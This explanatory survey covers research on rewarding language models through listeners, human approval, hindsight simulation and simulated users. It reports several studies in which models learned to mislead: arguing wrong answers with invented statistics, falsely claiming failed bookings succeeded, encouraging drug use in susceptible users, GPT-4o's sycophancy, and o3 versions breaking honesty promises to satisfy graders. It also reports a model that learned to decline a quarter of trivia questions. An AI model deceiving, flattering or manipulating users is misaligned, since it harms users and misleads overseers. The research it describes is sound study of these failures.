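The researchers took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers, and had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write ten responses to each. A program checked whether each response was correct. Mistral-7B also played the listener, and was told to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept or reject each response based only on how confident it sounded. The researchers replaced the answer in each response with a marker, because the listener otherwise accepted most responses.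 A response counted as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above the median of 0.66.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" A right answer that the listener accepts ("Canberra, I'm certain") and a wrong answer that it rejects ("Sydney, but I'm guessing") tie for best. A right answer that it rejects ("Canberra, perhaps?") ranks next, and a wrong answer that it accepts ("Sydney, without a doubt") ranks last. This ranking allows five kinds of preference pair. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained the speaker with DPO on 2,757 pairs of each kind, or 13,785 in total.

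For the human test, the researchers chose 100 new questions, half of which the original model had answered wrongly. Five annotators played a trivia game in which they decided whether to accept each answer from a "teammate". After the researchers removed the questions that annotators could answer themselves, 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained model remained. The table shows the results and the points awarded for each outcome.

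| Outcome | Points | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted | +1 | 31 | 30 |
| Wrong answer, rejected | +1 | 10 | 24 |
| Right answer, rejected | −0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | −1 | 32 | 17 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model. They accepted 76% of the original model's wrong answers and 41% of the trained model's. They also accepted 31 of 37 right answers from the original model and 30 of 37 from the trained one, but a test with so few answers could easily miss a fall of ten percentage points.

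An automatic test on 1,000 questions showed a larger drawback. The trained model declined to answer 25% of the questions, compared with 1% before training, and its share of right answers fell from 55% to 45%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at about 60%. The original model had answered about a third of the declined questions correctly, so the refusals removed some right answers along with more wrong ones. None of the training examples contained a refusal. Some of the 24 wrong answers that people rejected were probably refusals, which are easy to reject. The problem was smaller for versions of Llama 3 that were already chat assistants, which declined 5% to 8% of the questions after training.

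The listener's reward also did not account for politeness. The trained model ended one correct answer about Pearl Harbor with "Duh", and the researchers warn that users may find this tone annoying. Training on human preference labels could have penalised it.

### A listener that gives probabilities

A reader's trust in an answer is usually a matter of degree. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore used a listener that gives a probability to each possible answer. Their speaker, Llama 2 7B, writes a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question. The listener then reads the paragraph and the question, and the speaker's reward is

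R = log f(y | question, paragraph),

where f is the probability that the listener gives to the correct answer y. This is the loss from the reference game with its sign reversed, and with answers in place of images.

This reward is highest on average when the listener's confidence matches the speaker's real chance of being right. Suppose the speaker's preferred answer is right 60% of the time and there is only one alternative. If the paragraph leads the listener to put 60% on the preferred answer, the average reward is −0.67. If it leads the listener to put 95% on that answer, the average falls to −1.23, because the penalty is severe in the 40% of cases where the answer is wrong.

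The speaker first had to learn to express uncertainty. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs on each topic from the original model and had another model summarise them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. They fine-tuned the speaker on these summaries before using the listener's reward, and also applied a KL penalty.

The comparison speaker was trained on the same questions but rewarded only for correctness. People read paragraphs from both speakers and estimated how likely each answer was, without using their own knowledge. Their estimates were better calibrated with the listener-trained speaker, and they chose the right answer at least as often. Part of the difference probably comes from the summaries, since the comparison speaker had never learned to state its confidence. The listener's reward also contributed, improving both calibration and accuracy beyond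 what the summaries had achieved.

### Mathematics solutions and a small verifier

In mathematics, a reader can check the reasoning as well as judge the tone. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to make solutions easier to check by training the speaker (the "prover") with a much smaller model as the listener (the "verifier"). In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took a thousandth as much computation as pretraining the prover.

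Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, a new verifier learns from problems with known answers to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trains against it in two roles, which a prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role, it has to get high scores from the verifier with correct solutions, and in the sneaky role, with incorrect ones. The next verifier also trains on these solutions, including the incorrect ones that fooled the previous verifier.

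The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score exceeds the average for that problem and role. If the average is 1 and a solution scores 3, the helpful prover gets 2 when the solution is correct and −2 when it is incorrect. The sneaky prover gets −2 when it is correct and 2 when it is incorrect. Either prover gets −1 for a solution that scores below the average, even when the solution is the helpful prover's and is correct.

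For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover on correctness alone. It became much better at the problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible.

Seventy-five people then judged whether solutions were correct, with a limit of 45 seconds for each, and made 15,983 judgements in total. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the prover trained on correctness alone than with those from the starting model. With the helpful prover, their speed and accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems.

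The large number of judgements makes this stronger evidence than the trivia test with five annotators, although all the problems came from one collection of school mathematics. But the helpful prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained on correctness alone.

Kirchner and colleagues also found that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the models' training went on, which suggests that the small verifier and people overlook similar mistakes. But this was a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

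The verifier keeps learning, as a joint listener does, so it and the helpful prover could develop a private code. For example, the prover might open each solution with a particular phrase, and the verifier might learn to treat that phrase as a sign of correctness. Something similar happened in the early rounds, when a very small model could identify almost perfectly which role had written a solution. By the last round, it could do little better than chance. This is probably because the sneaky prover benefits from copying any style that the verifier associates with correctness, and the next verifier then learns that the style doesn't guarantee it.

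The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. When the verifier was as large as the prover, training did not make it harder to fool. The solutions were hard to read in both cases, though Kirchner and colleagues say poor training settings may be partly responsible.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution for the verifier without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of school mathematics problems and the translator on 56.9%, while a single prover trained much as in the earlier study reached only 22.3%. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong solution convincing. Kim and Lee used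 small models and did not test the rewritten solutions on people. They also note that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have exaggerated its disadvantage.

### How much the known answers explain

A speaker rewarded only for acceptance gains by persuading the listener every time, even when its answer is wrong. In the trivia game, the points also depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the listener accepts only answers that sound confident. If the speaker has a 30% chance of being right, sounding sure earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and sounding unsure earns 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. With a 90% chance, sounding sure earns 0.8 and sounding unsure earns −0.35. The speaker should therefore sound sure only when its chance of being right is above about 57%.

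Kirchner and colleagues tested a similar reward, in which the prover had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score. After enough training against an early verifier, the prover got fewer than 20% of its solutions right. People did not become significantly better at judging its solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot. The fall in correctness is clearer evidence that a listener's approval is a poor reward by itself, even when the listener has learned from known answers.

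Training on correctness alone is not enough either. It made mathematics solutions harder for people to check, and in Band and colleagues' experiment it left readers with less accurate estimates of their own chance of being right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tried it, but measured the result only with the listener they had used for training. A right answer received a higher acceptance probability than a wrong one 54% of the time with the original Mistral model, 58% after training on correctness and 74% after training with the listener (chance is 50%). The researchers did not show the correctness-trained model's answers to people, so their human test can't separate the effect of the listener from that of the known answers.

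Newer models show a similar tension between accuracy and usefulness to a reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected the written reasoning of 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave increasingly long portions of it to two much weaker models and measured how often those models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write slightly less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, although Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first. The scores of open reward models did not track usefulness, so a reward model and a listener can rate the same text differently. Because the only readers were weak models, the experiment doesn't show which of the two better matches human readers.

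The known answers also can't explain why the language stayed intelligible, because speakers in the image games wrote nonsense even though the correct image was known. In the trivia game, a meaningless phrase that reliably made the listener accept right answers would have worked as well as "I'm certain".

Other features of the experiments probably prevented this. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' listener judged only responses that the original model had written, and the speaker then learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it had no chance to search for strange text that the listener would accept. The reranking speakers in the image game were similarly limited to choosing among ordinary captions, and they also did well with people. Band and colleagues limited the search with a KL penalty. Kirchner and colleagues did too, and they also kept training new verifiers on the prover's latest misleading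 solutions. The listeners' tasks may also have been easier to imitate, since a language model and a person will usually agree on whether a sentence sounds confident.

None of the experiments varied these features separately and tested the results on people, so how much each one matters is uncertain. Most plausibly, because the answers were known, the speaker was rewarded for persuading the listener only when it was right, while limited optimisation or a changing listener kept its wording understandable. A developer who copies only the known answers can't count on the same result. Kirchner and colleagues also expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

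### The likelihood of a satisfied reply

Some listener rewards need neither preference labels nor correct answers. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) describes a listener that predicts the user's next message. If a response is helpful, thanks should be more likely to follow than a complaint. The researchers wrote 30 positive messages, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and 30 negative ones, such as "That makes no sense!" The reward is

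average log P(positive message | conversation) − average log P(negative message | conversation),

where the conversation includes the response. Suppose that the average log probabilities after one response are −12 for the positive messages and −15 for the negative ones, so its reward is 3. If the figures after another response are −14 and −13, its reward is −1. To train a speaker, the researchers sampled several responses to each prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair.

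They compared this reward, calculated with the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with reward models trained on large sets of human or GPT-4 judgements. The table includes two of these, PairRM and ArmoRM. Preference accuracy is the average over seven datasets and excludes an eighth that ArmoRM had trained on. The last column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained speaker's answers to those of a GPT-4 model, after a correction for length. The speaker's win rate before training was 28.7%.

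| Source of the reward | Annotations for the reward | Preference accuracy | Speaker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up likelihood | None | 67.5% | 32.6% |
| Follow-up likelihood after fine-tuning | 100,000 written comments | 72.2% | 35.2% |
| PairRM | About 490,000 | 66.0% | 35.9% |
| ArmoRM | About 1 million | 76.3% | 41.4% |

The simplest version predicted preferences slightly more accurately than PairRM, even though it needs no new annotations. But it was well behind ArmoRM, and PairRM produced a better speaker. Fine-tuning the listener on written feedback, reworded to sound like a user's reply, improved both the listener's accuracy and the speaker's win rate. The results also depended on the speaker model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate fell from 29.7% to 28.8% after training with the simplest version.

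These win rates come from a judge model, so they don't show whether people found the trained speakers more helpful. The listener reacts with verdicts such as "You did a fantastic job following my instructions", which makes it close to a judge model writing as the user. Because the reward is computed without a correct answer, it can favour a wrong response that would please a user who doesn't know it is wrong.

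In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used follow-up messages from real users' chats to rewrite unsatisfactory responses. They also trained a reward model that takes account of each user's earlier conversations. Both methods improved personalisation and instruction-following over strong baselines.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) derives a training signal for each word of the model's response. The signal is the difference between the log probability the model assigns to the word when given the user's later reply and the one it assigns without it. In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", receives a full sentence and complains. The unwanted words are less probable given the complaint, so training discourages them.

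Real reactions can be a narrow signal as well. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will respond to a message with a "love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. These reactions are concentrated in areas such as recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI, and users often give them to end a conversation warmly. The researchers combined this reward with one for helpfulness, based on expert preferences, and one for safety. Using real users instead of a simulated one removes the simulation's errors, but what users like may still differ from what helps them.

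### A listener that supplements preference labels

Developers can also combine a listener with human preference labels. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a model to predict which of two generated images people prefer. The model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. A frozen listener sees the images and the reasoning, but not the final choice, and gives a probability p to the image that people preferred. The reward is

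r = format + 0.5 × correct + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5),

where "format" is 1 if the output has the required form and "correct" is 1 if the choice matches the human preference.

In this formula, the human label always outweighs the listener. A correctly formatted output earns at least 1.5 if its choice is right and at most 1.25 if its choice is wrong, even if its reasoning completely convinces the listener of the right image. The listener can therefore change the ranking only among outputs with the same choice, which makes the reward harder to exploit than one based on persuasion alone.

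On test images similar to the training data, the listener raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 67.4%. On images from newer generators, where at least 20 people had voted on each pair and mostly agreed, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, each with a margin of 1.2 points. The share of outputs in which the final choice contradicted the reasoning, as measured with a judge model, fell from 10.1% to 8.3%.

Gambashidze and colleagues also replaced the models' written reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking." Accuracy hardly changed for the model trained without the listener (72% to 73%) but fell from 76% to 70% for the listener-trained model. The listener's reward had apparently made the model rely more on its written reasoning. People supplied the preferences in this experiment but did not evaluate the explanations, so the experiment did not test whether the reasoning also became more convincing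 to human readers.

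## Human approval tested against truth and later outcomes

Paying people to label outputs makes sense if people approve of good outputs and reject bad ones. Researchers can test this when they know the correct answer, or when they can see what happens to someone who follows the speaker's advice. Their results suggest that approval is a good guide when people can see what matters in the output itself, but is unreliable when they have to take the speaker's word for something.

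### Labels for style and labels for summaries

Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style using only 5,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive style. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave about the same result. Readers can immediately recognise a cheerful sentence, so approval and quality are nearly the same in this task.

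To judge a summary, the labeller also has to read the source and check the summary's claims against it. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the language model copied 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. However, they preferred just the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary 55% of the time for posts and 60% for articles.

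The copied summaries were mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the speaker's summaries for each of the two types of text, and 26 and 29 of them contained only claims that the source supported. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so it was reasonable for them to prefer copied text to a bad paraphrase. But this does not explain why they also rejected the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers wanted the speaker to learn, probably because copied text is quick to check.

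The researchers did not notice the problem in time to correct it. New labels went into the reward model during training, so a careless labeller's choices could affect the speaker before anyone identified that person. Careless labellers were also hard to identify. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers 46% of the time (guessing would give 25%).

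### Approval of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people approve of wrong answers before and after a language model is trained to win their approval. In the first task, the model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases.

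Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers in the reading task, and ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers compared the reading judgements with the answers of readers who had no time limit, and the programming judgements with the results of an average of 34 tests per problem.

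For the reading task, the researchers trained one speaker with a reward model trained on human evaluations of similar arguments, and another with one trained on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human evaluations of programs, so the programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

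| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the speakers' answers were correct hardly more often. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent the full three minutes on both reading speakers and slightly more time on the trained programmer than on the original one, so they had not become lazier.

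The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how the speakers misled them. Before training, the reading speaker sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the error obvious. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming speaker now wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, all of which its faulty programs often passed. By contrast, LACIE's training used known answers and led people to accept fewer wrong ones.

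Wen and colleagues also trained speakers on true correctness. These speakers became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people much less often, so the cause was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found a more specific cause. During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the passage. Training could therefore still make the speaker more convincing, but had little chance of teaching it to answer correctly.

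They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the speaker and the reward model. They also used a newer speaker and had it reason before answering. The speaker's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely exceeded chance, so access to the full passage explains most of the improvement. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

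Wen and colleagues responded that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. This is a fair description of many labelling jobs, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the speaker. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, so the original error rates remain valid measurements of how those speakers affected evaluators. The rates are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when the reward comes from someone who can't check the facts and the speaker can't find them.

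### Foresight and hindsight

Researchers can also test advice by what happens to the person who follows it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that a rating given straight after a conversation is partly a prediction. A customer who is pleased with a shop's chatbot expects the recommended product to be suitable, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

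They distinguish two values:

foresight value = E[ U(s, z) ], with s drawn from the person's beliefs b(s|z)

hindsight value = E[ U(s, z) ], with s drawn from a world model P(s)

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the person can expect from what they do next. A world model predicts what is true or what will happen. In both formulas, the speaker's words change z and so influence the person's decision. In the foresight value, they also change the beliefs the person uses to evaluate that decision.

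Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and, according to the world model, a television has a 30% chance of offering it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The customer's beliefs in this example are invented.

| Chatbot's statement | Customer's belief that it has 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
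| "It has 8K" | 90% | Buys | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| "I don't know" | 30% | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |

A reward based on foresight favours the false assurance, while one based on hindsight favours the honest answer.

This works only if the speaker's words don't affect the world model's prediction. If the world model is a language model, the developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt. The chatbot can then still persuade the customer to buy the television, but it can't change the television's resolution in the simulation. If the prompt included "It has 8K", the world model might simulate an 8K television, and the false assurance would earn a reward again.

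The world model can be somewhat inaccurate and still give the false assurance a negative value. If it put the chance of 8K at 40%, the value would be −0.2. At 60% the value would be +0.2, so an overly optimistic world model can still reward bad advice. But the speaker can't make the world model more optimistic by choosing its words differently.

Some consequences take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues also show how the length of the simulation affects the comparison between two speakers. If the simulation covers N steps after the conversation, the error from ignoring everything later is at most

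γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 0.05 after 50 steps. The formula assumes that the simulated outcomes are correct, so it can help a developer decide how far to look ahead but not whether to trust the simulation.

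### The shopping task and the trial with 200 people

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated online shop. The customer chooses one of three products, such as televisions or dishwashers, or buys nothing. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer needs one particular feature and in some versions also wants the lowest price.

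True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the required feature is 8K and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives 1 and the other 0.77.

The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, play the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy at each and then chose the shop whose service it preferred. In the immediate-feedback version, it chose based on the conversations. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the customer's requirement. Each version supplied 10,000 preference pairs for training smaller models as chatbots.

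One chatbot trained by reinforcement learning with immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the simulated customer's true utility was −0.71, meaning the advice left it worse off than buying nothing. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18. The utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes.

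They then ran a trial with 200 people, using two chatbots trained with DPO. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios with one of the chatbots, whose replies the researchers had generated beforehand. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

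| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

With about 100 people per chatbot, the difference between the first ratings could easily be due to chance. A developer who asked customers only once, at the end of the conversation, would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The first ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the chatbot that was not trained on immediate feedback. Training on immediate approval had therefore made people's approval less informative about true utility. The better test was cheap, with participants earning $1.10 each, or $220 in total.

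People evaluated the finished chatbots, but Llama-3.1-70B had supplied the training feedback for both, so the trial compares judgements made before and after the outcome, not human and model feedback. The same model was the listener when it chose a product and the judge when it compared the shops. With hindsight, the judge's verdict depended on what had happened to the listener.

Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten pairs of conversations, and in all ten cases the majority preferred the same shop as the model. This makes it plausible that human labellers would have made the same mistakes during training, but ten pairs is a small sample. Even if the true rate of agreement between the majority and the model were 75%, they would agree on all ten pairs about 6% of the time.

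Even with hindsight feedback, the chatbot could still mislead customers. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, so the purchase looked like a success. Penalising the omission would have required also showing the customer the products they didn't buy. The researchers tried this in simulation, but not in the trial with people.

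Outcomes in the shop are also easy to simulate, because a table lists every feature and the customer learns the result at once. Liang and colleagues ran similar simulations with restaurants and online courses, again using tables of features. Simulating what a course does for someone's career would require much more guesswork, and the researchers acknowledge that outcomes with several stages may need a more elaborate method.

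### Users who reward harmful advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings given directly by its users. The users were simulated, and another language model decided how each would rate a reply.

In one setting, users asked the speaker to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the speaker reported it. The speaker learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, the speaker acted as a therapy chatbot. Users told it that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The speaker learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

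Most people who seek therapy would probably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only some users susceptible. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were described as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the speaker learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

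A small calculation shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, while all others do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. A speaker that can distinguish the two groups earns 1 by giving each the response it rewards. This is only 0.04 more than good advice for everyone earns, so a developer who looked at overall satisfaction would notice little change, although the speaker now harms every susceptible user.

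Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not distinguish this speaker from the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also tried removing conversations that a judge model classified as harmful. With this filter, the speaker in the booking task stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination.

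Part of this result comes from the limits of approval itself, so it should also apply to real people. Users who can't see that a booking failed can't penalise a lie about it, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a reply helped the user or only pleased them. A speaker can also adapt to individual users if the users' messages reveal what they are likely to reward. Paid labellers are less exposed to this because the speaker usually has no information about the person who will judge its output.

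Other parts of the result depend on the simulation. Williams and colleagues decided in advance how susceptible users would react and gave them descriptions that differed from those of other users. In one setting, which the researchers call unrealistic, simulated users followed harmful advice, had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. No real users took part, partly for ethical reasons. The experiment is good evidence that a speaker can learn through training to find a small group whose approval rewards harm, if it can recognise the group's members. It doesn't show how many such people exist or how easily a speaker could identify them in ordinary conversations.

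In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and fine-tuned them on documents about what their grader rewards. Versions from later in training more often did what they had read the grader rewards. A late version that had explicitly promised to be honest broke that promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

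### Feedback from real users

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the reactions of real users without asking them for ratings. Their data were 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public chatbot by Meta, and users' replies to them. The researchers trained small models to predict, for example, whether a user would reply or whether the reply would be long or joyful. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate responses, and one of these models selected which to send.

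Crowdworkers compared the chosen responses with the original chatbot's. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. A language model labeled responses as controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Reaction used to choose the response | Lead over the original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
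| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing responses that were likely to get any reply did not improve the chatbot and made it more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest the chatbot may have provoked users into answering. Long replies were a more useful signal overall, although angry users can also write at length. Joyful replies gave the best combination of improvement and low controversy, but the researchers warn that avoiding controversy could mean avoiding serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

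All these reactions came from real people, so the differences depend mainly on which reaction the developer chose to reward. The small predictive models could still make mistakes, but choosing among 20 ordinary responses left little room to exploit those mistakes.

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

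The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had previously limited flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This resembles the difference between the first and second ratings in the shopping trial. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment separating their effects, so its account can't show how much the user ratings contributed.

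OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same type of signal the update had added to training, so a speaker that had learned to win approval by flattery could be expected to do well in it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when user trials look good.

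## Simulated users as training partners in longer conversations

A preference label records a judgement of an existing reply, but not how that reply changes what the user says next. Suppose that in a stored conversation, a user asks for a personal statement for a nursing course, the old assistant writes a draft, and the user answers that it is too formal. The assistant in training might instead ask why the user wants to become a nurse. A labeller can say whether that is a good question, but the stored conversation doesn't contain the user's answer, so nobody can see whether the question would have led to a better statement two turns later.

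A developer could pay people to continue every new conversation, or have a user simulator write the user's side. The simulator is far cheaper, but it may answer in ways people would not, and the assistant may learn to exploit those differences, as speakers did with single listeners in the image games.

### How small differences build up over a conversation

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, analyse what happens when an assistant trains on stored conversations. It writes only the next reply, and everything before that reply comes from the old assistant and its user. Let εᵢ be the average distance, at turn i, between the two assistants' probabilities for each possible reply. If a conversation has H turns, numbered from 0, and no turn can earn more than R_max, the total rewards that the two assistants can expect differ by at most

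R_max × Σ (H − i) εᵢ.

An early difference counts more than a late one because it affects every later turn. With R_max = 1 and a distance of 0.01 at each turn, the limit is 0.15 for five turns and 0.55 for ten, so doubling the length of the conversation almost quadruples the limit.

The formula limits the difference in either direction, so it doesn't prove that the new assistant will be worse. But it shows why stored conversations become a less reliable guide to an assistant's performance as they get longer. For example, an assistant that makes a mistake in its first reply will then face a confused user, and it may have seen few such conversations in training.

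Wang, Yuan and colleagues prove the same limit for simulation, with εᵢ replaced by the distance between the simulated and the real user's replies. A simulator therefore replaces one mismatch with another, and it helps only if it resembles real users closely enough.

### Who writes the user's turns and who gives the reward

A user simulator always writes the user's turns, but it doesn't have to supply the reward. If a simulated customer wants a refund, for example, the simulator can give a thumbs-up at the end, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments on manipulation. Alternatively, a judge model can score the whole conversation, or a program can check whether the refund appears in the shop's database.

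If a judge or a program gives the reward, the assistant isn't rewarded merely for pleasing the simulated customer. But the simulator still determines how hard the task is, and a customer who gives the order number without being asked, or who accepts the first offer, makes a high reward easy to earn. The judge can also make errors, which a more realistic simulator can't fix.

### Role-play compared with real users' messages

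In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared assistants that differed only in the simulator they were trained with, by having people choose between them. One simulator was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It received a summary of the user's goal and instructions to act like a person who puts in little effort and makes vague requests and occasional mistakes. Most earlier work used this kind of role-play, which requires no human data.

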